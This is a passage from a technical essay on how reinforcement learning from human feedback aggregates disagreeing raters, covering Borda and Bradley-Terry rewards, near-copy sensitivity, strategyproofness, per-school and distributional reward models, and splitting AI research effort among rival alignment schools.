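The right-hand side is y's Borda score, if a comparison of y with itself counts as a draw. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929, before the Bradley-Terry model existed, in a paper on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated the theorem for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

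Fitting one reward per output to the ten raters' comparisons gives about 0.54 for D, 0.32 for A, −0.32 for C and −0.54 for B. These rewards imply that raters choose D over A 55% of the time, but only four of the ten do. A single reward per output can match how often each output wins on average, but not the result for every pair.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons for a single task, with both outputs in each pair coming from the same pool. It also assumes the best-fitting rewards are finite. If every rater preferred one output to all the others, its reward would grow without limit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the order unchanged.

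Comparisons also leave out how strongly raters feel. If the three conceptual raters lowered their score for A from 2 to 0, A's mean would fall from 6.3 to 5.7, but no comparison would change. No training method can avoid this loss in general, because populations with different average scores can produce identical comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. A chatbot trained on their comparisons would learn to leave the grant out, even if it matters far more to the few who need it than it bothers everyone else. They also warn that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

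Many developers discard more information by reducing the votes on each pair to one majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many other outputs they beat. A beats every other output by six votes to four, so it now comes first, although four raters put it last. The full order is A, D, C, B, which is the empirical school's ranking and would be the same without the other four raters.

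### Near-copies

A Borda score depends on which other outputs are in the pool. Suppose an AI writes a second version of A, and every rater ranks it just below the original. With five outputs, the points run from four to zero, and A now has 28 to D's 24. No rater has changed their mind about A or D, but A gained ten points because all ten raters ranked it above the new version, while D gained only four, from the raters who prefer D to A.

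Copies that raters can't tell apart have a weaker effect. If raters split evenly between the versions, each new one adds five votes to A and four to D, so A takes the lead with the third. Extra versions of D also help A. A beats D head to head, so each one adds six votes to A and only five to D.

Language models often express the same answer in many wordings, whereas human candidates are seldom nearly identical. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of versions may reflect how developers sampled and filtered the outputs as much as what people prefer. An AI asked for research plans might propose the same benchmark study twenty times and a theorem once. Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs could make this worse. Once the policy learned to write mostly experiments like D, most comparisons would be against such experiments, and with these ten raters A would overtake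 D.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard Bradley-Terry training is sensitive to near-copies of outputs. Their remedy gives less weight to outputs with close neighbours, so that a cluster of near-copies counts about as much as a single output. In a test on answers to one question, with language models as raters, adding near-copies changed the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one.

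With these weights, D would keep its lead no matter how many indistinguishable versions of A joined the pool. D would still lose narrowly in the first example, where all ten raters put the copy below the original, because the guarantee applies only when raters treat nearly identical outputs nearly alike. The developer also has to decide what counts as similar. Two benchmark studies of different models might look like near-copies to a conceptual researcher but separate contributions to an empirical one.

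### When the reward model cannot score each output freely

The theorem lets every output have its own reward. A real reward model computes all rewards from the same parameters, so adjusting one output's reward shifts others. This can break two conditions that seem reasonable for any voting rule:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one output to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if the majority votes on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the rewards follow that ranking.

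Borda's rule always meets the first condition but can fail the second, as it does here by placing D above A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that a linear reward model, which adds up weighted features of an output, can fail both conditions even when no linear model fits the comparisons better.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the Pareto failure to a limit on the total weight features can receive. When raters disagree, training penalizes a large gap in reward because it contradicts some of them, so the feature weights can't all grow. Suppose the features are a plan's experimental detail and its relevance to advanced AI. Plan X has far more detail than Y or Z. Plan Z has slightly less detail than Y but slightly more relevance, and all the raters prefer Z to Y because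 they value relevance more. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in detail, so training may put most of the available weight on detail and rank Y above Z.

Hundreds of raters will seldom be unanimous, but three schools might easily agree that an experiment is better with a control group than without one. A reward model that scored the version without a control group higher would be hard to defend.

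Larger reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations of Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Pareto failures can also occur in neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Linear rewards regain Pareto optimality, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons are chosen to spread evenly over all directions in feature space and the outputs in every pair differ by the same amount. They can still violate majority consistency.

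Ge and colleagues propose filling the ranking one place at a time, roughly in order of contests won, and giving an output a place only if a linear reward can rank it there without overruling a unanimous vote. This meets both conditions if a linear reward could reproduce each rater's own ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, remove that requirement by adding a separate correction to each output's reward and keeping the total correction as small as possible. The corrections exist only for outputs that people have already rated, so they can't help score new research. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a real dataset, this reduced violations of the conditions by 16% compared with ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

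Pareto optimality looks worth this trouble, but majority consistency is a more doubtful goal for a pool of rival schools, because any school with more than half of the raters would then decide the whole ranking.

### Other rules for combining votes

A developer could instead give each school one vote. The results below compare this rule with the original pool.

| Rule | Six, three and one raters | One vote per school |
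|---|---|---|
| Borda score | D | D |
| Majority labels | A | D |
| Highest worst-school score | D | D |
| Nash learning or maximal lottery | A | D |
| Favourite of a random voter | A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | A, B and C, a third each |

The worst-school rule judges each output by its lowest average score from any school. A and B score 2, C scores 4 and D scores 6. This protects small schools, but it also lets a low rating from the one formal researcher override high ratings from everyone else. The rule also requires a record of which school each rating came from, which a pooled dataset lacks.

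A milder version maximises the average while guaranteeing everybody a minimum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers. Average welfare fell as the guaranteed minimum rose, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. In the ten-rater example, requiring a minimum of 5 from every school would leave only D.

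Instead of using a reward score, Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy against versions of itself to find one whose outputs raters would prefer at least half the time over any other policy's. For a single task with a fixed list of outputs, the solution is a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among the outputs such that no other set beats it on average. Here the lottery chooses A every time, because A wins every contest. If majorities formed a cycle, like the one among projects X, Y and Z under Arrow's theorem, the lottery would choose each project a third of the time.

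One attraction is that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, although near-copies can. Another is a worst-case guarantee. Suppose raters have hidden scores between 0 and 1, and each prefers y to z with probability s(η × the difference in that rater's scores), so votes follow the scores closely when η is large. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that the best possible average score can be up to about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves. No rule can guarantee a lower ratio when each rater supplies one comparison. With a pooled reward and no penalty for changing the policy, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

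Even with that guarantee, Nash learning isn't better on every task. In the ten-rater example, it picks A, which has a mean of 6.3, over D, which has a mean of 6.9.

Picking a random rater's favourite each time keeps the most variety, because even the formal school gets its theorem a tenth of the time. But D never appears, since it is nobody's first choice, and the average score falls to about 5.6.

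With one vote per school, no school has a majority, and every rule except the random one chooses D. In this example, changing the schools' weights has more effect than switching between Borda's rule and Nash learning.

### Exaggerated ratings

The example so far assumes that raters score honestly. But a single empirical rater could put A first by scoring it 10 instead of 9 and scoring D 1 instead of 7, which would change the means to 6.4 for A and 6.3 for D. The conceptual and formal raters could retaliate by giving A a 0 and D a 10. If all ten raters pushed their scores to the limits, A would average 6 and D 4. The scores would then show only how many raters preferred each output, not how strongly.

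Comparisons limit how much one rater can change the result, but raters still have an incentive to exaggerate. If two empirical raters ranked D last instead of second, its Borda total would drop from 20 to 16, below A's 18. If all six did this, C would rise to 18 and tie with A, so a school that exaggerates too much may help an output it dislikes.

The same tactic works against the worst-school rule. If the formal researcher reported a 3 for D instead of a 6, D's lowest score would fall below C's 4, and the rule would choose the theorem.

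A researcher who thinks the field overrates benchmark work might mark it down to compensate, and regard this as good judgment. We don't know how often alignment researchers would do this. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites evidence that online workers lie about their experience or equipment to qualify for better-paid tasks, but that is a different motive.

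A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when at least three candidates can win, a rule that doesn't use chance is strategyproof only if one voter always decides. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) extends this to rules that produce a full ranking, assuming that voters want the result to agree with their own ranking on as many pairs as possible. No such rule can treat voters equally, respect unanimous preferences and be strategyproof if there are at least five candidates and an even number of voters, or four candidates and a multiple of four voters. The theorem doesn't cover the ten-rater example with four outputs, because ten isn't a multiple of four, but it does apply once the copy of A makes five outputs.

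Some rules at least limit how much a voter can gain by lying. Lederer measures this gain by the number of pairs on which the result agrees with the voter's true ranking. Under Borda's rule, lying can raise that number from zero, so the proportional gain has no limit. The Minimal Compromise rule, which orders candidates by the worst rank that any voter gives them, limits the gain to a factor of two with four candidates. It would put D first, since nobody ranks D below second. In a large pool, though, almost every output would be somebody's last choice, so the rule could barely distinguish between them.

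*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the trained policy instead of the ranking. They prove that one strategic rater can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But they prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can also end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare.

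Their own proposal fits a separate reward to each rater and takes the median weight on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. An extreme report can't move a median far, so a rater gains little by exaggerating. The method approaches the best policy as raters and data increase, if policies can vary each feature independently. That condition seems doubtful for research, where more mathematical rigour may leave less room for experiments. A median also favours a majority school, so in the ten-rater example the median scores are the empirical school's.

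Choosing a rater at random and following their favourite is fully strategyproof, because a rater's vote matters only if they are chosen, and lying would then give them a worse result. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss in welfare has no limit in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The loss was limited on four datasets about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas. The schools could fare worse if their best compromise is nobody's favourite, as with D.

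Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the examples above. Their result applies to a system that chooses between two outputs with the probabilities that the fitted reward implies. On average, such a system affects raters' welfare as if it followed a randomly chosen rater on each choice. Reinforcement learning instead pushes the policy towards the output with the highest reward, so a small exaggeration that changes which output ranks first can change most of what the policy writes.

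Hao and Duan keep raters honest by giving more weight to those whose reports prove accurate. Their examples include traffic reports that road sensors can later confirm, but much alignment research can't be checked this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can reward honest opinions without a known right answer. But such payments may have little effect on a researcher who believes the rival school's agenda is dangerous.

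### The case for pooling

A pooled reward is simple because the developer doesn't have to define schools, decide how many there are or record who belongs to which. It also uses all the data, which helps because much of what raters judge, such as whether a plan is clear or an experiment has a control, has little to do with schools. A single formal researcher could hardly supply enough ratings to train a separate reward model, but their ratings still improve a shared one.

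Borda's rule also tends to favour work that few raters reject. In the ten-rater example, unlike majority labels or Nash learning, it selects the experiment that might settle a dispute between the schools, even though one school has a majority.

The classic reply, which Halpern and colleagues trace to the voting theorists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, is that rewarding broad acceptability can favour bland work over distinctive work. If D were replaced by a tidy literature review that empirical raters scored 5 and everybody else scored 6, every rater would still rank it second. It would still get D's 20 points, so a reward model trained on comparisons would rank it above the benchmark method, the argument and the theorem. A model trained on the scores would put the review second, because it averages 5.4 against A's 6.3. Asking for scores therefore gives some protection against bland research,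 but it also makes exaggeration easier.

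## Separate reward models for each school, and models that predict the spread

A developer can keep rival opinions separate instead of merging them into one score. A per-rater reward model learns from one person's ratings, and a per-school reward model learns from the ratings of one school. A single reward model can also take the school's name as part of its input and predict how an empirical or a formal researcher would score a given output. A distributional reward model predicts how widely raters' scores for an output will spread, so it doesn't need to identify the raters or their schools.

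With enough data, these models would give the following results for the benchmark method (A) and the disputed experiment (D) in the ten-rater example.

| Reward model | Learns from | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | all ratings together | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Per-rater (ten models) | one person's ratings each | six give 9, three give 2, one gives 3 | nine give 7, one gives 6 |
| Per-school (three models) | one school's ratings each | empirical 9, conceptual 2, formal 3 | empirical 7, conceptual 7, formal 6 |
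| School as an input (one model) | all ratings, labelled by school | same as per-school | same as per-school |
| Distributional, bell curve | all ratings, unlabelled | mean 6.3, standard deviation 3.3 | mean 6.9, standard deviation 0.3 |
| Distributional, categories | all ratings, unlabelled | 60% chance of 9, 10% of 3, 30% of 2 | 90% chance of 7, 10% of 6 |

The per-rater, per-school and school-as-input models can all use standard training methods. They differ only in which ratings they are trained on and whether those ratings are labeled. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that these labels are often missing in practice, so a developer has to plan for them before collecting data.

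*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise between one model per person and one model for all. It fits a few shared reward functions, then gives each rater a weight for each function, with the weights adding up to one. If two of the functions matched the empirical and conceptual schools, the predicted rewards for a researcher with half the weight on each would be 5.5 for A and 7 for D. A new rater has to supply only enough ratings to estimate a few weights.

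### TIGER, a reward model for each researcher

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of per-rater models on research ideas. It used 400 research requests that people had submitted to a service called Hypogenic AI. Five AI models each contributed one idea per request, making 2,000 ideas in fields from machine learning to the humanities. Two doctoral researchers from one lab rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated every idea, using seven scores for qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

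Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores for 320 of the requests. They then tested all five models on the other 80, counting how often each model ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as the rater. They left out ties, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| Whose ratings (accuracy, %) | Terra's model | Gemini's model | Haiku's model | Researcher 1's model | Researcher 2's model |
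|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Gemini | 83.6 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Haiku | 82.7 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Researcher 1 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| Researcher 2 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 74.6 | 80.0 |

Each rater's model predicted that rater best. Each researcher's model also predicted the other researcher fairly well, but Haiku's model was little better than guessing for Researcher 1 and worse than guessing for Researcher 2. Some of that gap may arise because the models trained on AI ratings were also given a literature review, while the models trained on human ratings were not. Even so, a developer who used Haiku as a cheap substitute for these two researchers would have trained on preferences that differed from theirs.

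Gu and colleagues trained five policies, one per rater, from the small model Qwen3-8B. Each policy wrote eight ideas per request. Before scoring, a separate model rewrote each idea in neutral language so that persuasive wording would not raise its score from the rater's model. The idea's reward was that score minus penalties for format, length and five weaknesses: misrepresenting the literature, and lacking novelty, feasibility, significance or coherence. For every policy, the same AI judge set the penalties for the five weaknesses.

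Each rater then chose between ideas from their own policy and ideas from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. The three AI raters also compared their own policies with one another's.

| Judge | Own policy against GPT-4.1 | Own policy against other raters' policies |
|---|---|---|
| Terra | won 46 of 76 (61%) | won 19 of 30 against Gemini's, 22 of 30 against Haiku's |
| Gemini | won 52 of 76 (68%) | won 29 of 30 against Terra's, 19 of 30 against Haiku's |
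| Haiku | won 43 of 76 (57%) | won 20 of 30 against Terra's, 19 of 30 against Gemini's |
| Researcher 1 | won 19 of 30 (63%) | not tested |
| Researcher 2 | won 17 of 30 (57%) | not tested |

The human results are weak evidence. A researcher with no preference would have about a 10% chance of picking their own policy at least 19 times out of 30, and about a 30% chance of picking it at least 17 times. The comparison between policies is a better test of individual taste, because a policy could beat GPT-4.1 just by writing better ideas. However, no human took part in the comparison between policies.

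Gu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using Terra as the only judge. Terra preferred the full version to one without the five quality penalties in 69 of 76 comparisons, to one without the taste model in 51, and to one without neutral rewriting in 45. For this rater, the quality penalties, which all the policies shared, mattered more than the personal taste model.

Data from two people in one lab can show that a reward model can learn a researcher's taste, but not that researchers divide into schools. Researcher 1's own model beat the colleague's by only 1.9 percentage points, which is at most 15 pairs of ideas. The two researchers may have similar tastes because they share a lab, because they had similar training, or because people's tastes are similar in general. An experiment on schools would need several raters from each of at least two schools. If per-school models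 are worth building, a model trained on one formal researcher's ratings should predict another formal researcher's ratings better than a model trained on an empirical researcher's ratings does.

### Learning a taste from fifteen comparisons

Few alignment researchers will rate 2,000 ideas. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms for only 15 comparisons each and tested their method on ten more.

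An AI model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The method then predicts that a researcher prefers proposal X to proposal Y if

(sum over criteria of weight × (X's score − Y's score)) + adjustments from rules > 0

The rules cover cases where a criterion matters more or less than usual. Every researcher starts with the same weights and rules, which Fan and colleagues fitted to the verdicts of three AI judges. The judges could see what later happened to the work, including its citations. Each researcher's 15 comparisons then shift the weights and may add personal rules.

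The shared starting point alone scored 0.680. A score of 1 means predicting every choice correctly regardless of which proposal came first, and confident choices count for more. Adjusting the weights gave 0.679, and adding personal rules gave 0.693. There were only 70 test comparisons, so the total gain from personalisation is worth about one comparison.

Results for individuals changed more than the average. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. The shared starting point could not be right about both people on any of those five, but the personalised version was right about both on three. Across all ten pairs, the number of correct predictions rose from four to eight for one researcher and fell from seven to six for the other.

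Personalised rankings also seemed useful in practice. Twenty researchers from four fields explored proposals that came either from this method or from a language model given the same record of their choices. When they engaged more with one of two competing proposals, that proposal came from the personalised method 68% of the time.

The starting point still mattered after personalisation. When Fan and colleagues replaced it with other AI judges and repeated the 15-comparison adjustment, the score fell to between 0.583 and 0.667. In alignment research, if the starting point were fitted mostly to empirical researchers, a formal researcher's model could still partly reflect the empirical school's taste.

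### Predicting the spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning in 2023 to detect what they call hidden context: anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. One version gives each output a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(y preferred to z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(z)²))

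where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores. Training fits either one to the raters' comparisons, as it does with the Bradley-Terry formula. The spread doesn't disappear with more data, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of ratings.

The method also produces a single measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

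r² = variance of the outputs' means / (variance of the means + average variance within an output)

For the ten raters' scores, r² is 0.16, so 84% of the variation depends on who is rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested r² on chatbot answers, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two without labeling which was which.

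A bell curve has only one peak, so it describes output A poorly. It would peak at 6.3 and put more than 60% of its probability between 3 and 9, where there are no scores. It would also predict that 57% of raters prefer D to A, when only 40% do. The categorical version correctly predicts 40%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing the distribution's shape in advance. Its model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score, and repeated draws can cluster around several values. The more human raters disagreed about an answer, the more often the predicted scores had several peaks.

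Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine a bell curve, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They add two yes-or-no questions about each output, one on whether it is better than a low threshold and one on whether it is better than a high one. If 84% of raters put an output above 4 and 50% put it above 7, its mean must be 7 and its standard deviation about 3. Adding the questions improved reward models on four datasets, with other AI models giving the answers.

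However, the remedy assumes that a bell curve fits. For output A, the same six raters would answer yes whether the threshold was 4 or 8. Fang and colleagues' equation divides by the difference between the two results, so here it would divide by zero. The method would be least reliable for the outputs on which the schools disagree most.

### From a spread to a reward

A developer who knows the spread must still decide how to use it in the reward, and the ratings can't settle whether to be cautious or bold. A cautious developer might subtract one standard deviation from each mean, which gives 6.6 for D, 3.3 for the theorem C, 3.0 for A and 1.3 for the argument B. A developer looking for ideas that some experts love might add one standard deviation instead, which puts A first with 9.6, followed by B with 7.5, D with 7.2 and C with 6.3.

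Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The categorical model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when answers were compared by its average prediction, and 13% of the time when they were compared by a score near the bottom of its predicted range. Its accuracy about helpfulness stayed at 66%. This caution made sense because low scores in that dataset often indicated harm. A low score for research may indicate a fatal flaw, or it may come from a school that dislikes the whole approach.

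Wang and colleagues usually average their model's draws to get a reward, but that doesn't solve the problem, because it would give A a 6.3 again. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diverse opinions can still end up selecting a single target.

A spread also doesn't show who disagreed with whom. Suppose another output gets the same ten scores as A, but its six 9s come from three empirical raters, two conceptual raters and the one formal rater. A distributional model would describe both outputs identically, although raters split between schools on A and within schools on the other output. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording which raters disagree, about which outputs and how confidently, before choosing how a system should respond.

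*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models on comparisons that aren't labelled by group. The aim is for the weighted share of models that prefer an answer to match the share of raters who prefer it. The method adds models one at a time, training each new one mainly on the comparisons that the earlier ones match worst. Two to four models often matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six.

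Such a set can match every vote and still describe people who don't exist. In the ten-rater example, the empirical raters rank the outputs A, D, C, B, the conceptual raters B, D, C, A, and the formal rater C, D, B, A. Now imagine a different pool:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | A, D, C, B |
| 3 | D, C, B, A |
| 1 | C, D, B, A |

Every pair of outputs gets the same votes in both pools. But in the imaginary pool, half of A's supporters rank B second, and three raters, rather than none, rank D first. Halpern and colleagues accept that unlabelled comparisons can't reveal the true groups, and aim only to match the votes. Matching the votes may be enough for a chatbot that should offer a range of answers, but it isn't enough for a developer who wants to know what formal researchers think.

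### Small schools and changing opinions

Per-school models require a lot of work from each rater in a small school. At six minutes per idea, the pace TASTE allowed before discussion, 2,000 ratings take 200 hours. Ten raters could split that into 20 hours each, but if only one were available, that person would need five full-time weeks.

A model that takes the school as an input needs fewer ratings from each school, because it learns what the schools agree on from everyone's ratings, as a pooled model does. But where a small school disagrees with the majority, the model's predictions for it may drift towards the majority's opinions. If the formal rater's score and the pool's average each counted for half of the prediction, the theorem would get 6.9 from the "formal" setting instead of 9, so the formal school's score would partly reflect the other schools' opinions.

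Halpern and colleagues also object to fixed groups because people's preferences change with the context. Schools change over time too. A striking experiment might persuade many conceptual researchers that a method works, but a reward model trained on their old ratings would still give it low scores. Gu and colleagues kept each rater's model fixed while training the policy, and leave changing preferences to future work. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* includes a stage for updating its jury of simulated raters, but people would still need to provide new ratings to keep up with the school and to correct the over-optimisation that Ye and Benton observed.

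### Whether a separate standard shelters weak work

A school with its own reward model no longer has to persuade its critics. French economists argued over a similar arrangement in 2014 and 2015. A national council decides who may become a lecturer or professor, and it has a separate section for each discipline. According to *The general context* by AFEP, an association that campaigns for pluralism in economics, only six of the 120 economics professors appointed between 2005 and 2011 belonged to minority schools. AFEP proposed a new section for research closer to the other social sciences, with a four-year trial. The ministry supported the plan in December 2014.

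Jean Tirole, who had just received the Nobel prize in economics, wrote to the minister to object to the new section. In *Lettre de Jean Tirole*, he called for a single standard based on journal rankings and review by internationally recognised peers. He argued that the section would let "heterodox" economists escape that judgment, and that this would encourage relativism about knowledge. On 13 January 2015, the ministry told AFEP that it would not create the section.

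AFEP's *Open letter to Professor Jean Tirole* (2015) replied that the single standard was not neutral. Rankings depend on citations, and a larger school produces more citations, so its journals rank higher whatever their quality. In *Olivier Favereau Interview* (Kiddey, 2015), the economist Favereau said that the new section would also have judged people by their publications, but in a wider range of journals, and that mainstream economists could have joined it.

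Tirole also suggested having a sample of international prize winners choose between two essays, one for the section and one against, and called such a verdict indisputable. But if most of the prizes go to one school, its members will cast most of the votes. A developer who asked the most cited alignment researchers whether small schools deserve their own reward models would have the same problem.

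Swann's *On Jean Tirole's letter to the French Higher Education Minister* quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "no one would cross a bridge built by a heterodox engineer". Swann answers that orthodox engineers who refused to learn from collapsed bridges would be just as worrying. Kay's comparison supports Tirole where everyone can see failures, but it supports him less in alignment research, where nobody can yet run the decisive test.

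The section never opened, so we can't tell from the dispute whether it would have protected weak work. Both sides' arguments still have some merit when applied to reward models. Flawed proofs and badly controlled experiments should lose reward whichever school produced them, and outsiders can often spot them. Outsiders are less reliable judges of whether a rival school's question matters. A developer could therefore have raters from all schools judge correctness and use each school's own model to score importance.

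TIGER's rewards have roughly this form, with one quality judge for everybody and a separate taste model for each rater. But the quality judge also scores novelty and significance, so part of the seemingly common standard is a matter of taste. AFEP's four-year trial suggests another safeguard. Each school's reward model could expire after a fixed period unless the school's members confirm that it still represents them and outside critics have had a chance to show where it rewards mistakes.

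## Dividing research effort among the schools' reward models

A developer with a reward model for each school can give each school a share of the AI's research effort and let that school's reward model direct the share, instead of combining the schools' scores back into one number. The result resembles an investor's portfolio.

Suppose a developer has 100 agent runs, each of which is one AI agent working on one project, and divides them among the schools in the ten-rater example in proportion to their number of raters. The empirical school's 60 runs go to benchmark methods like A, the conceptual school's 30 go to arguments like B, and the formal school's ten go to theorems like C. No runs go to experiments like D, because no school rates D highest. If the developer instead used a compromise reward, such as the mean score, all 100 runs would go to experiments like D.

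To get a real portfolio, the developer needs a separate policy for each school, or one policy whose instructions name the school. If the developer instead trained one policy without naming the school, and picked a school at random in the same proportions to score each training task, the average rewards would equal the pooled ones, and the policy would learn to write D.

### How the shares depend on returns

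Let c be the developer's credence in a school, meaning the probability that the school is right about which research matters. Suppose a school's research is valuable only if that school is right, and that x runs then achieve f(x). The developer wants to maximise

c₁f(x₁) + c₂f(x₂) + c₃f(x₃), where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 100

If returns diminish steadily, the best split is the one where moving a run from one school to another gains nothing. At that split, c × f′(x) is equal for every school that gets any runs, where f′(x) is what one more run would add.

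With constant returns, f′(x) never changes, so the school with the highest credence gets every run. With logarithmic returns, f′(x) is 1/x, so each school's runs are proportional to its credence. With square-root returns, f′(x) is 1/(2√x), so each school's runs are proportional to its credence squared. For credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Returns | Empirical | Conceptual | Formal |
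|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root (four times the runs achieve twice as much) | 78 | 20 | 2 |
| Power of 0.3 (ten times the runs achieve twice as much) | 69 | 26 | 5 |
| Logarithmic (every doubling adds the same amount) | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Fast saturation (every 14 runs achieve half of what remains) | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Critical mass (a slow start, and full results at 60 runs) | 54 | 46 | 0 |

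Small schools do better when returns diminish quickly, unless research needs a critical mass. If it does, ten runs would achieve only about 7% of what the formal school could do with 60, so the developer would do better to give those ten runs to someone else. Letting a small school save its runs for one large project might avoid this.

Nobody has measured these curves for alignment research, and the choice between them matters a lot. The formula should also multiply the credence in each school by the value its work would have if that school were right. If that value is twice as high for the conceptual school as for the others, its weight doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and square-root returns then give the empirical and conceptual schools about 49 runs each.

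### Who sets the credences

Headcount is the easiest source of credences to defend in public, but a school's share of researchers is not the probability that it is right. Square-root returns magnify the error, because the best split then allocates runs in proportion to the square of each credence. An agenda with 500 researchers would get 2,500 runs for every one given to an agenda with ten.

If we give the three schools equal credence, each gets a third of the runs under any of the curves with steadily diminishing returns. But a school could then gain runs by splitting in two, just as it could gain seats in a rater pool that gives every school the same number.

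The developer could use its own beliefs instead. A developer who gave the conceptual school 60% and the others 20% each would, with square-root returns, assign 82 runs to the conceptual school and nine to each of the others. This makes it clear who is responsible for the agenda, but the AI would mostly study what the developer already favored, which the developer may have consulted rival schools to avoid.

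### Why a community should not all follow the best bet

The saturation and critical-mass curves come from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which is about how a community of scientists should divide its efforts. In one of his examples, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. They all use X-ray crystallography because they agree it is more likely to reveal the structure than guesswork with toy models. They still haven't found the structure, because only the models would have revealed it.

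Suppose N chemists choose between two methods, and a method with n chemists succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. If at most one method can work, the best number to assign to the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, prospects of 0.6 and 0.3, and k = 0.05, the best division is 57 chemists on the better method and 43 on the worse one. If k is only 0.005, all 100 should use the better method.

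Kitcher found that selfish chemists might divide their effort among rival methods better than high-minded ones. If everyone whose method succeeds has an equal chance of a prize, a crowded method becomes less attractive, and under some conditions the chemists divide roughly in proportion to the methods' prospects. A developer could imitate this by making runs that use the same approach share a reward. But Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer, and for much alignment research they can't. Directly setting the share of runs that use each approach seems more practical.

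Another reason to protect unpopular agendas is that a field stops learning about whatever it abandons. In 1954, a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that shows the ulcer-causing bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea decades later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

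The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this problem with simulated scientists who choose whichever of two methods looks better and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can make the whole community drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's communities did better when scientists had fewer contacts or were stubborn, but when they were both isolated and very stubborn, they often failed to agree. Communities benefit from transient diversity, in which scientists pursue different methods long enough to test them and then converge.

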